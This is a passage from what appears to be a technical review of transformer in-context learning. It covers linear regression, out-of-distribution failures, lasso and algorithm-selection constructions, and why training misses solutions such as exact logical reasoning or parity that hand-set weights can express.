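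To find the obstacle, Liu and colleagues made the task easier by giving the network a current estimate of the weights along with the examples, and training it to output the gradient itself. The main problem was noise from training on small batches. When the network is close to an accurate solution, the update from one batch mostly reflects which problems happened to be in it. Liu and colleagues measured how well the updates from different batches agreed. They lowered the learning rate while agreement was high, raised it when agreement was low, and averaged the updates over time. Three-layer networks trained this way computed the gradient with an error of $10^{-13}$. Using such a network repeatedly inside an ordinary gradient descent loop solved the regression problem with an error of about $10^{-12}$.

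The recipe shows that training can find a very precise gradient step when that step is the training target. In this experiment, though, ordinary code outside the network ran the loop that turned the steps into an algorithm. A single network learned at most four steps in sequence, with an error of $10^{-10}$. Deeper networks needed layer normalisation to train stably, but it made small networks over a thousand times less precise. Liu and colleagues say they did not achieve end-to-end learning of gradient descent.

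### Larger targets

To test generality, they changed the size of the targets by drawing the true weights from a wider distribution. They kept the singular values of the input matrix fixed so that a step size that worked in training would still work. When the scale was ten times that of training, the error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of about $10^8$, while the precision of gradient descent with a fixed number of steps stayed at the same order of magnitude.

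This result is more informative than the plateau. Least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent from zero, Newton's iteration and GD++ all produce predictions of the form

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, y_i ,$$

where the coefficients $c_i$ depend on the inputs but not on the targets. Multiplying every target by ten therefore multiplies the prediction, the correct answer and the error by ten, and the squared error by a hundred. This is true however few steps the method takes, and also if each step uses a fixed preconditioning matrix. The observed increase was a million times larger, so no method of this form describes the network over the whole range.

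Gradient descent may still describe what some of the layers do. GPT-2-style transformers, the usual choice in these experiments, have a final layer normalisation that limits the size of the vector from which they compute the prediction. The prediction therefore has a fixed maximum, so the model cannot predict targets far beyond the training range even if its earlier layers run gradient descent perfectly.

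The softmax is not the only cause of such failures. Linear attention, which has no softmax, did almost as badly as the transformer on unfamiliar targets, and its repeated steps eventually diverged. BaseConv, the other architecture that Liu and colleagues trained with their special recipe, lost about 10,000 times less accuracy on these targets than the transformer did.

### Inputs in new directions

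Hill and colleagues changed the direction of the inputs instead. They chose a random 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional input space and projected every training input onto it, but let the true weights point anywhere. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer for 500,000 steps on prompts with 40 examples each, then tested it on inputs from the orthogonal subspace and from the whole space.

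The network did well on inputs from the training subspace and much worse on inputs from the orthogonal one, although the problems there were exactly as hard. When inputs mixed the two, the error rose gradually as the orthogonal share increased. Training for up to three times as long made no appreciable difference.

The experiment rules out ordinary least squares, ridge regression, Newton's iteration, GD++ and gradient descent with a single step size. All of these depend on the inputs only through their dot products. The orthogonal subspace is a rotated copy of the training subspace, and rotations preserve dot products, so each algorithm has the same average error on both subspaces, even if it is stopped after a few steps. The algorithms not ruled out treat some directions differently from others, as preconditioned gradient descent does.

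In a second test, Hill and colleagues multiplied all the inputs by factors between 0.5 and 10. Least squares and ridge regression were almost unaffected, but the error of a transformer trained at scale 1 grew quickly as the scale moved away from 1. This is weaker evidence than the first test against the idea that the transformer uses an approximate method, because gradient descent with a fixed step size would also fail, as the single linear layer of Zhang and colleagues does. When Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on scales 1, 2 and 3 together, its error grew much less.

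Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of the failure inside the network. For each prompt, they collected the final-layer activations at the input positions into a matrix and computed its singular vectors, the directions that account for most of the activations. On prompts from the training subspace, two directions dominated and were nearly the same for every prompt. They call these two directions a spectral signature. On prompts from the orthogonal subspace, the activations spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt.

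They tested how well the signature separates the two kinds of prompt by measuring how closely each prompt's top two directions matched a reference pair and marking out the region that should contain 95% of familiar prompts. About 94% of new prompts from the training subspace fell inside this region, but only 19% of those from the orthogonal subspace did. For a network trained on the whole space, the figures were 91% and 93%, so the drop came from the restricted training and not from the subspace.

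The signature also matters for the output. The readout vector turns activations into a prediction. On familiar prompts, the top two directions accounted for about 90% of its squared length and the next eight for under 1%. On unfamiliar prompts, the top two accounted for 35% and the next eight for 39%. Errors tended to be higher on prompts that matched the reference directions less closely.

The signature is therefore a promising way to detect prompts unlike the training data, but it does not identify the algorithm the network runs. A network that runs a well-tuned preconditioned method on familiar inputs could show the same pattern, and so could one that does something else.

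### A method tuned to the training data

Someone who thinks that transformers learn gradient descent could accept these failures and reply that the network runs a preconditioned version, whose matrix training settled only in the directions it covered. A single layer of linear attention shows how this could happen. Its prediction is $b^\top B\, x_{\text{query}}$, where $b$ is the average of $y_i x_i$ and $B$ is the preconditioning matrix. Let $Q$ be the projection onto the training subspace. On every training prompt $Qb = b$ and $Qx_{\text{query}} = x_{\text{query}}$, so

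$$b^\top B\, x_{\text{query}} = b^\top (QBQ)\, x_{\text{query}} .$$

The training error depends only on $QBQ$, which is 100 of the 400 entries of $B$ in coordinates aligned with the two subspaces. Gradient descent therefore leaves the other 300 entries at their starting values. On a prompt from the orthogonal subspace, the prediction depends only on 100 of those 300.

If the untouched entries are close to zero, the layer ignores the orthogonal part of every input. Hill and colleagues included a baseline that does the same: it deletes the orthogonal part of each input, keeps the original targets and runs least squares on what remains. On inputs that mix the two subspaces equally, the deleted part acts as noise in the targets. By a standard formula, the baseline's average squared error with 40 examples is then about 3.4, compared with 5 for always predicting zero. The transformer's errors on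 mixed inputs did not match the baseline's, so Hill and colleagues reject the idea that it simply performs least squares on the familiar part of the input.

That comparison does not test the case in which the untouched entries are far from zero. The predictions for orthogonal inputs would then be more or less arbitrary, with no reason to match the baseline. This is a real possibility for their network, because almost nothing in training would have removed leftover values. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, was at most $10^{-6}$. At their learning rate, it would have shrunk an untouched weight by about 0.005% over the whole run.

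Hill's baselines therefore refute the specific versions of the reply but not a vague one. A deep softmax network has no single matrix $B$, and a theory that allows any behaviour on new inputs explains little about that behaviour. The vague version could be made testable by predicting that networks trained from different random starts will agree on the training subspace and disagree on the orthogonal one, and that stronger weight decay will move their errors towards those of the projected baseline.

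The table compares the candidates with trained transformers on the three tests. In the last row, the first two results come from Hill and colleagues, and the third comes from Liu and colleagues, who used different networks.

| Method | Inputs in new directions | All inputs ten times as large | All targets ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact least squares | Still exact | Still exact | Still exact |
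| A few gradient steps, one step size | Same error | Error rises sharply | Squared error 100 times as large |
| A few steps with a matrix fitted to the training data | Can fail | Error rises sharply | Squared error 100 times as large |
| Trained transformers | Error rises sharply | Error rises sharply | Squared error about $10^8$ times as large |

A tuned matrix is consistent with the first two tests but not with the third, unless the output stage is to blame.

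### When the restriction falls on the weights

The reply is more convincing for another of Hill and colleagues' experiments, in which the inputs could point in any direction but the true weights stayed in a subspace. The network again failed when the weights came from the orthogonal subspace. Hill and colleagues treat the two experiments as equivalent, but the failures have different causes. Because the inputs here cover every direction, training does determine how the network responds to them. Ignoring the orthogonal part of the weights is correct during training, because that part is always zero.

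The specialisation that explains the network's later failure also lets it learn from fewer examples. When the training weights lay in a subspace of 5, 10 or 15 dimensions, the network's error on similar prompts levelled off after about that many examples. Ordinary least squares needs 20 examples in every case because it doesn't use the restriction to a subspace.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, worked out how large the failure should be. As prompts get longer, the prediction of the best single linear layer approaches

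$$x_{\text{query}}^\top\, U U^\top w ,$$

where the columns of $U$ span the $r$-dimensional training subspace. The layer takes one gradient step and projects the result onto that subspace. If the test weights lie in a subspace rotated by an angle $\theta$ from the training one, the projection loses the part of length $\lVert w \rVert \sin\theta$, and the average squared error is

$$r \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2 ,$$

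with $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise. Without noise and with $r = 5$, a rotation of 30 degrees gives an error of 1.25. A rotation of 90 degrees gives 5, as bad as always predicting zero.

Kwon and colleagues then trained a six-layer GPT-2-style transformer on the same data. On long prompts, its errors matched the formula at the angles they tested. This is much better evidence for the reply than the fact that Hill's tests didn't rule it out, because a theory of tuned methods quantitatively predicted a full transformer's failures without being fitted to them. But this is still only a match between outputs, and any method that converges to least squares within the training subspace gives the same errors.

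When the weights in each training prompt instead came from one of two orthogonal subspaces, both the linear layer and the transformer handled weights at every angle between the two, although such weights had zero probability in training. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) state in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* that, in general, the linear layer succeeds on long prompts if the weights lie in the combined span of the training subspaces and fails if they lie outside it. Their GPT-2-style networks behaved the same way.

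Full transformers do not always generalize to every weight vector in the span of those they were trained on. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained ten-layer transformers on regression tasks whose weight vectors had length 1 and lay within a set angle of a fixed direction. Even a narrow cone of such vectors spans the whole space, but networks trained with a maximum angle below about 120 degrees did well only on weights like those in training. With a larger maximum angle, they did equally well on weights pointing in any direction, including opposite the fixed one. The threshold was about the same in lower and higher dimensions and in networks with two, three or ten layers.

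Above the threshold, the networks generalised better than the optimal Bayesian predictor for their training data, which assigns zero probability to weights outside the cone. They behaved much like least squares, but their error did not fall to zero after ten examples, as it does for least squares. So if the training tasks are varied enough, training can produce a method that works for weights in all directions. Goddard and colleagues suggest that Hill's networks failed because their test tasks were orthogonal to every training task, which is a more severe change.

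### Several layers fitted to a few kinds of data

A tuned method can also fail in directions that training did cover. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, proved this for linear attention networks in which each layer takes one gradient step with its own preconditioning matrix.

The simplest case shows the mechanism. Suppose the inputs in each prompt vary equally in all directions, with variance $s$, and layer $t$ has just a step size $a_t$. After $L$ layers, the error as a multiple of the correct answer is

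$$(1 - a_1 s)(1 - a_2 s) \cdots (1 - a_L s) .$$

Suppose that every training prompt has $s = 1$ or $s = 10$, and that the network has five layers. Four layers with step size 1 and one with step size 0.1 give zero error on both kinds of prompt. But at $s = 10.1$, the product is $(-9.1)^4 \times (-0.01)$, so the network's error is about 69 times the size of the correct answer. A network with four layers of step size 0.1 and one of step size 1 also has zero training error, but its error at $s = 10.1$ is negligible.

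The fragile network doesn't behave like gradient descent inside, either. If its four large steps come first, at $s = 10$ the error grows to 6,561 times the correct answer before the last layer removes it. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the error can fall from layer to layer for every input covariance only if all the layers have the same weights.

Their main theorem about failure extends the example. For some training distributions, some weights achieve the lowest possible training error, but their error on other data grows about ninefold with each added layer. Because this growth is exponential, even an exponentially small difference between the test and training data can make the average error substantial.

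Looping, or using the same layer repeatedly, prevents this. With one shared step size $a$, the product becomes $(1 - as)^L$, so no step can cancel error that another step amplifies. In the example, $a = 2/11$ leaves 37% of the error after five loops at both $s = 1$ and $s = 10$, less at every value in between, and 41% at $s = 10.1$. The looped network is less accurate on the training data, but the shift increases its error only slightly, and 20 loops reduce the 37% to about 2%. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the best looped network works across almost the whole range of variances, as long as the training data include enough prompts near the top of the range in every direction.

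The theorem about fragile weights is itself an existence proof. It shows that some of the best solutions are fragile, but not that training finds them. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on prompts with two, five or nine different variances between 1 and 8, and tested them on variances up to 0.5 away from those. The looped networks were more robust each time, and the difference was largest with two training variances. This suggests that training finds less robust weights when the data allow it, at least in these simplified networks.

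Looping does not produce a general-purpose solver. Gatmiry and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for any weights, looped or not, in networks whose attention is linear or sets negative scores to zero. For every noiseless problem, multiplying the examples' inputs and targets by some factor between 1 and $2^L$ leaves the correct answer unchanged but puts the network's answer off by at least a quarter. This happens because the product above is a polynomial in $s$ that equals 1 at $s = 0$, and such a polynomial cannot stay close to zero over an arbitrarily long range.

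Ordinary gradient descent avoids the problem by adapting its step size to the data and continuing until it converges. A fixed number of these layers with fixed step sizes cannot do this for inputs of every scale. The theorem does not cover standard transformers, because softmax and layer normalisation both involve division, which a network could in principle use to rescale its inputs. Hill and colleagues' networks had both components, and their errors still grew as the inputs got larger.

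## Do trained transformers run the lasso or choose between algorithms?

The candidate algorithms so far, from a single gradient step to Newton's iteration, all approximate the least-squares or ridge solution. Bai and colleagues built transformers for two harder jobs, computing the lasso and selecting between several methods according to the examples in the prompt. Trained transformers do well on tasks that seem to call for each of these abilities, but it is much less certain that they run the lasso or select between methods to do so.

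### Building the lasso

The lasso minimises $L(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$, where $L$ is half the average squared error. The penalty has a kink wherever a weight is zero, so plain gradient descent does not suit it. Proximal gradient descent deals with the two terms in turn. It takes an ordinary gradient step on $L$, then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount:

$$z = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t), \qquad (w_{t+1})_j = S_\tau(z_j), \qquad S_\tau(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\,\max(|z| - \tau,\, 0),$$

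with $\tau = \eta\lambda$. The function $S_\tau$ is the soft threshold, which sets any weight smaller than $\tau$ to exactly zero.

Dataset A from the earlier constructions has inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with targets 2 and −1. With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the first gradient step from zero gives $(1, -0.5)$, which the threshold turns into $(0.4, 0)$. The next two steps give $(0.6, 0)$ and $(0.7, 0)$, approaching the lasso solution $(0.8, 0)$. Ridge regression would shrink both weights by the same factor, leaving the second nonzero.

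Each layer of the construction performs one such step. Attention takes the gradient step and the feed-forward block applies the threshold. Every position stores the current $w$ next to its example, so an attention score can equal the prediction error $w^\top x_j - y_j$, with a multiple of $x_j$ as the value.

A head uses $\max(q_i^\top k_j, 0)/N$ instead of the softmax as the coefficient of the value $v_j$. Each coefficient then depends only on its own score, whereas with a softmax, raising one score lowers the coefficients of all the other positions. A single head cannot produce a negative coefficient, but two heads with opposite signs can, because $e = \max(e,0) - \max(-e,0)$ for any error $e$. Two heads therefore compute the gradient exactly. In the longer version of their paper, Bai and colleagues attribute the change to "technical convenience". They suggest that the results could extend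 to softmax attention but do not prove it.

The feed-forward block adds its output to what is already there, so it has to supply the difference between $S_\tau(z)$ and $z$:

$$S_\tau(z) - z = \max(z-\tau,0) - \max(-z-\tau,0) - \max(z,0) + \max(-z,0).$$

Four hidden units per input dimension are enough.

The theorem gives a network with two heads per layer and

$$\left\lceil \beta B^2/\varepsilon \right\rceil + 1$$

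layers. Here $\beta$ is a bound on the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/N$, $B$ is at least twice the length of the lasso solution, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the result may lie above the minimum of the lasso objective. With $\beta = B = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that makes 801 layers. The convergence bound in the proof is loose enough that about 100 would do, but halving $\varepsilon$ still doubles the depth. In the ridge construction it adds only a constant number of layers.

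A second theorem covers random data in which only $s$ of the $d$ true weights are non-zero. The prediction error then exceeds the noise variance $\sigma^2$ by a fraction of order $s \log d / N$, so irrelevant inputs add very little error. The required depth is of order $(1 + d/N)/\sigma^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the size of the true weights. This bound goes to infinity as the noise goes to zero, so it gives no finite depth for the two best-known experiments on sparse regression, which used no noise.

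### Networks trained on sparse data

Garg and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, training their usual 12-layer network on 20-dimensional functions with three non-zero weights. On the scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the network's error was 0.58 with five examples and 0.09 with ten, compared with 0.62 and 0.08 for the lasso. They tried five penalties for the lasso and kept the one that did best with ten examples.

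This match differs from the one with ridge regression on noisy data, where ridge was the best possible predictor, so any good network had to match it. Here neither the network nor the lasso is close to the best possible. Without noise, four examples almost always identify the function, because only the correct set of three inputs can fit all four exactly. A program could find that set by trying all 1,140 possibilities. The network and the lasso both failed to use most of the information in five examples.

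So the similar errors need an explanation, and one possibility is that the transformer runs an approximate lasso. But Garg and colleagues compared only the sizes of the errors. If the two methods' errors at five examples were uncorrelated, their predictions would differ by 1.2 in mean square, twice the error of either method. Comparing the predictions themselves, or the fitted weights, would be a much better test.

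In the second, less favourable experiment, Bai and colleagues trained five 12-layer networks, each on a different task, with the same ReLU attention as in their proofs. The networks matched the best standard method on four tasks. On the fifth, sparse regression, the network beat least squares but matched the lasso only for some choices of penalty. Training did not reach the accuracy of a well-tuned lasso, although the lasso theorem applies to this type of network at a greater depth.

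In *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024) examined networks trained on sparse regression, where at most four of the 16 inputs affected the output. They switched off one attention head at a time and measured how much the error rose. In the first layer all the heads mattered about equally, while in each later layer one head mattered much more than the rest. They then removed all but the most important head from every later layer. After some further training, the reduced network performed almost as well as the original at every layer, and better than a network that had only one head per layer throughout.

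From this they inferred a two-stage algorithm. The first layer estimates how strongly each input correlates with the target and multiplies the input by that estimate:

$$\hat r_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij}\, y_i, \qquad \tilde x_j = \hat r_j\, x_j .$$

The later layers run gradient descent on the rescaled inputs. In terms of the original weights, each step is $w \leftarrow w - \eta \hat R^2 \nabla L(w)$, where $\hat R$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\hat r_j$. This is gradient descent with a preconditioner computed from each prompt. On dataset A, the first step with $\eta = 1$ gives $(1, -0.125)$, so the second weight is small but not zero.

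This procedure differs from the lasso in having no threshold. With more examples than dimensions, it would converge to ordinary least squares if run long enough, so its advantage depends on stopping early. Chen and colleagues prove that it can have lower error than ridge regression on sparse problems. By their analysis, its error is comparable to the lasso's, up to logarithmic factors, when examples outnumber dimensions, and worse otherwise. A network could therefore do about as well as the lasso on many prompts without setting any weight to zero.

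The evidence that the first layer does a different job from the rest is fairly good, because it comes from intervening on the network by switching heads off. The evidence for this particular rescaling is weaker. Chen and colleagues ran gradient descent on the first layer's output at several query positions, and found lower errors when that output came from networks with four or eight heads than from a network with one. Many useful transformations of the inputs would also lower the error. Their analysis also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, where Bai and colleagues' construction applies the soft threshold.

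*On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) proves that a transformer can also run a variant of LISTA, a family of methods in which training tunes the steps and thresholds of proximal gradient descent. Lasso-like accuracy could therefore come from any of at least three algorithms that transformers can run.

### Two constructions for selecting a method

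Algorithm selection here means that a network with fixed weights uses different methods on different prompts. (*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) uses the phrase to mean which of two algorithms a network learns during training.) Bai and colleagues construct two mechanisms that select a method for each prompt.

The first copies a routine that statisticians use to pick a ridge penalty. An extra entry in each token marks the example as training or validation data. The network runs $K$ ridge regressions with different penalties side by side on the training examples, then computes their average errors $L_1, \ldots, L_K$ on the validation examples. With two methods, the prediction is $q f_1 + (1-q) f_2$, where

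$$q = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L_1 \le L_2, \\ 1 - (L_1 - L_2)/\gamma & \text{if } L_2 < L_1 < L_2 + \gamma, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and $\gamma$ is a fixed tolerance. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and validation errors of 0.33 and 0.30, the first method gets 70% of the weight although it did slightly worse. The construction keeps a single method only when the errors are far enough apart. It could not switch abruptly in any case, because a network of this kind computes a continuous function of its input.

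The network needs at most $3K + 1$ heads per layer. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy, and the last three layers do the validation. Bai and colleagues apply the mechanism to prompts whose noise level is one of $K$ values, each requiring its own penalty. A network with order $\log N$ layers has an error within order $(\log K / N)^{1/3}$ of the lowest possible. For two noise levels and 20 examples, this is about 0.33, ignoring constants, so the guarantee is weak for prompts as short as those in the experiments.

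The second mechanism tests the data first. Bai and colleagues illustrate it with what they call a toy problem, the choice between linear regression and logistic regression. One attention layer with six heads measures what share of the labels are 0 or 1. A second layer turns the share into a number $s$, which is 1 if all the labels are binary and 0 if at most half of them are. The final prediction is

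$$s\, \hat y_{\text{logistic}} + (1 - s)\, \hat y_{\text{least squares}} .$$

The depth again grows only logarithmically with accuracy. The least-squares part needs three heads per layer, but the number of heads for the logistic part grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error, so an error of 0.01 needs roughly 10,000 heads, ignoring constant factors. A related test measures how strongly inputs and targets correlate, so that the network can withhold a prediction when the correlation is weak. This test needs three layers with at most two heads each.

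Neither mechanism saves computation, since the layers for every candidate method run on every prompt. A network that works by validation should therefore contain the predictions and validation errors of all $K$ methods, including the rejected ones, and probes can test for these.

### Training on mixtures

Bai and colleagues also trained networks on mixed data. One, a decoder like that of Garg and colleagues, was tested at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5. With 20 examples, its error was close to the lowest possible at both levels, and it did better than ridge regression with any single penalty. Networks trained at only one of the levels did well at that level but worse at the other. Another network, trained on a mixture of linear regression and classification, came close to the best standard method for each task.

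The noise experiment shows that the network adapts to the prompt, because ridge regression with a fixed penalty could not have done as well. The classification experiment is an easier test than it looks, because least squares is already a reasonable classifier there. When the inputs are normally distributed, the expected value of $y_i x_i$ points in the direction of the true weights even though the labels are only 1 and −1. The network could therefore use one method for both tasks and change only the final step.

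Bai and colleagues conclude that a single network that performs well on several tasks must be selecting algorithms "to some extent". That is right if selecting means adapting to the prompt, but good performance on several tasks does not show that the network contains several methods and picks one.

### Why low error does not reveal a switch

Suppose each prompt has one of two noise levels, $\sigma_1$ or $\sigma_2$, and let $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ be the predictions of ridge regression with the right penalty for each. The predictor with the lowest expected squared error does not choose between them. It averages them:

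$$\hat y = p\, \hat y_1 + (1-p)\, \hat y_2 ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first noise level given the examples. Bai and colleagues derive the weights. For noise level $k$, which makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the prompts, the probability is proportional to

$$\pi_k\; \sigma_k^{-(N-d)}\, \det\!\big(X^\top X + d\sigma_k^2 I\big)^{-1/2} \exp\!\left( -\frac{\lVert y \rVert^2 - y^\top X \hat w_k}{2\sigma_k^2} \right),$$

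where $\hat w_k$ is the ridge solution. They did not try to build this formula into a transformer, and point out that its weights depend on the data in a complicated way.

A network could get almost the same error in at least two other ways. It could switch to whichever method looks more likely, or it could run a single ridge regression whose penalty is a smooth function of the data, such as a constant times the estimated noise variance. The linear transformers of Vladymyrov and colleagues do a crude version of the latter, using a term that shrinks large targets.

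The cost of using a weight $q$ in place of $p$ is easy to calculate. It adds

$$(q - p)^2\, (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)^2$$

to the expected squared error. If $p = 0.9$, switching entirely to the first method costs only 1% of the squared difference between the two predictions.

On long prompts the cost disappears. Take 40 examples in 20 dimensions, with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5 equally common, and let $R$ be the sum of squared residuals that least squares leaves. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the lower level is then approximately

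$$\frac{20}{2}\ln 25 - \frac{R}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.1^2} - \frac{1}{0.5^2}\right) \approx 32 - 48R .$$

At the lower noise level, $R$ is typically about 0.2, which gives odds of billions to one in favor of that level. At the higher level, $R$ is about 5, and the odds in favor of the higher level are far more extreme. So the average and the switch agree to many decimal places. A smooth estimate of the noise variance is typically off by about a third, but this matters little because the error changes slowly near the best penalty.

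The theorem on mixed noise levels supports the same point. The validation network does not compute the Bayesian average, yet its error approaches the lowest possible as prompts get longer. So we can't tell from near-optimal error alone whether a network computes that average.

### Telling a switch from an average

The mechanisms differ on individual prompts. One can keep the examples fixed, vary the query, and solve $\hat y = q\,\hat y_1 + (1-q)\,\hat y_2$ for $q$ at each query, where $\hat y$ is the network's prediction.

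| Mechanism | $q$ across queries, same examples | $q$ as the residuals grow |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0 for all queries, or 1 for all | Jumps |
| Bayesian average | The same for all queries, usually between 0 and 1 | Follows the formula for $p$ |
| One ridge regression with a smooth penalty | Differs between queries | Changes gradually |

The last row follows because ridge regression shrinks different directions by different amounts. Suppose the estimated noise level is 0.18. Ridge regression with the matching penalty then gives $q = 0.90$ for a query along a direction in which $X^\top X$ has eigenvalue 80, and $q = 0.66$ for one along a direction with eigenvalue 1. No single pair of mixing weights reproduces both predictions.

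With 40 examples, the Bayesian weight on the lower noise level falls from 99% to 1% as the estimated noise rises from about 0.17 to 0.20, so even a true average would look like a switch. With shorter prompts or closer noise levels, the average changes slowly enough to distinguish it from a switch. A causal intervention would be a stronger test. If the network computes a quantity like $s$ in the second construction, changing only that quantity should replace one method's predictions with the other's on every query.

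Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, came closest to such a test. They trained a network the same size as Garg and colleagues' on an equal mixture of two kinds of 20-dimensional linear function, one with all weights non-zero and one with only two non-zero. With 16 examples per prompt, this network was about as accurate on each kind as a network trained on that kind alone.

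Yadlowsky and colleagues then tested functions with other numbers of non-zero weights. On very sparse and very dense functions, the network's predictions were nearly identical to those of the corresponding specialist. On functions with about four non-zero weights, its predictions differed from those of both specialists, and they concluded that the network was "predicting something in between".

This result counts against both a simple switch and the exact Bayesian average. The data had no noise, and no function with two non-zero weights can fit 16 examples from a function with four. The exact average would therefore give the sparse kind zero probability and agree with the dense method. A network that treated the data as slightly noisy would give the sparse kind some probability, so its predictions could fall between those of the sparse and dense methods.

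But the measurements were averages over many prompts, so a network that followed the sparse specialist on some and the dense specialist on others would also appear to be in between. The same measurements could settle the matter. Let $a$ and $b$ be the network's mean squared differences from the two specialists, each divided by the mean squared difference $\mathbb{E}[D]$ between the specialists themselves. If the prediction on each prompt gives weight $q$ to one specialist and $1-q$ to the other, then

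$$a + b = 1 - \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\,q(1-q)\,D\,]}{\mathbb{E}[D]},$$

where $D$ is the specialists' squared difference on that prompt. A switch makes $q$ either 0 or 1 every time, so $a + b$ is exactly 1. An equal average on every prompt gives 0.5. Yadlowsky and colleagues plot both differences but do not add them, and leave the question of mechanism aside. It was still unresolved in April 2026, when *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) called the way transformers select the correct rule from the prompt "an open question".

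### Beyond the training mixture

Whatever the mechanism, it did not generalize far beyond the training data. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained another network on straight lines and cosine curves in one dimension. It predicted well on either kind. When they added a line and a cosine together, its predictions were reasonable if one part dominated but erratic if both contributed substantially. Neither switching between the best line and the best cosine nor averaging them would have helped, because the sum requires fitting both parts at once.

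Network size also mattered. On the mixture of sparse and dense functions, a network with 0.2 million weights did relatively poorly. On the sparse functions, even one with 1.2 million weights did much worse than the full network, which had 9.5 million.

*Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) objects that earlier studies of selection tested models on functions from the same classes used in training. It reports that selection also occurs on prompts from arbitrary function classes. This is compatible with the failures above, since a network can apply a familiar method to an unfamiliar function and still predict badly.

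The networks had less trouble with rare functions from a familiar class. The cosine curves in training had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The networks still made reasonable predictions at fairly uncommon frequencies, but their predictions failed as the frequency moved into the range almost absent from training.

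## Why can training miss a solution that the architecture can express?

The gap between what hand-set weights can do and what training finds also appears outside regression. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the performance of trained networks. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. Altabaa and colleagues point out that predictions that a task is easy tend to come from handcrafted constructions, which training may never find.

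When training misses a construction, the training error is a first clue to why. A low error means that training found some way to fit the data, as it did in the regression networks that failed only on unfamiliar prompts. If the error stays high, training hasn't found a way to fit the data, even though one exists.

### Another rule fits the data

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave an early example of the first case. It used BERT, a 12-layer transformer that is small by current standards, on simple logic problems. Each problem lists facts, rules such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and a query. The network has to decide whether the query follows. A problem has up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and takes up to six steps of reasoning.

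They first set BERT's weights by hand. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer applies every rule whose conditions the network has already proved. With these weights, BERT solved every problem that needed at most ten steps.

They then trained BERT on 560,000 problems, generated in one of two ways. In the first, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out the answers. In the second, they picked the answers first and wrote rules that agreed with them. Either method can produce every problem in the class, so a network that had learned to reason should do well on problems from both. The table shows the accuracy on problems that need six steps.

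| Training problems | Tested on rules-first problems | Tested on answers-first problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | 69.2% | 99.0% |

Training on a mixture of the two kinds did not solve the problem. The network did well on both, but its accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the answers-first method.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's reliance on statistical features of the problems, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer is more often "true" when there are many rules. Among rules-first problems with 80 rules, it was "true" 92.7% of the time. When they rebalanced the training data so that the number of rules barely predicted the answer, accuracy on six-step answers-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Since only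 the training data changed, this is good evidence that relying on the number of rules caused part of the failure.

Most of the gap remained, though, and removing more shortcuts soon requires generating far more problems. If a share $p$ of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", balancing the answers means generating at least $1/(2(1-p))$ times as many problems. For problems with one particular number of facts, the factor was 5.5. It rose to 20 for problems that also had a particular average rule length, and to 56 when the number of rules was held fixed too.

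The shortcut fit the data slightly less well than the hand-set weights. Averaged over all depths, the network trained on rules-first problems got 1.4% of new rules-first problems wrong, whereas the hand-set weights get none wrong. With so few errors left to remove, training pushes the network only weakly to replace a collection of shortcuts with an exact algorithm. In regression, a flawed solution can fit the training data as well as any other. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that some of the weights with the lowest possible training error fail badly when the inputs change slightly.

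### The solution breaks when the weights change slightly

Parity is the standard example of the second case, in which training finds no fit. The task is to say whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Transformers can express this function, but on long strings they rarely learn it. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proposed an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, and later research has built on it.

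It starts from the average sensitivity of a function, which is the number of single-bit flips that would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$. For parity this is $n$, because every flip changes the answer. For majority, which tests whether there are more ones than zeros, it is of order $\sqrt{n}$. For a function that returns the first bit, it is 1.

Attention is poorly suited to highly sensitive functions. If a head averages evenly over $n$ positions, flipping one bit changes the average only by order $1/n$, and the network has to magnify this into a completely different answer. Layer normalisation can do so by dividing by a very small standard deviation, but then a small change in the weights can have a large effect. If the standard deviation is 0.001 and a change in the weights raises it to 0.002, the magnification drops from 1,000 to 500.

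Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem about what happens to a network $T_\theta$ when a random change $\Delta$ of size $\rho$ hits its weights. For a network with outputs $\pm 1$, width $d$ and $L$ layers, where $d > 12L$,

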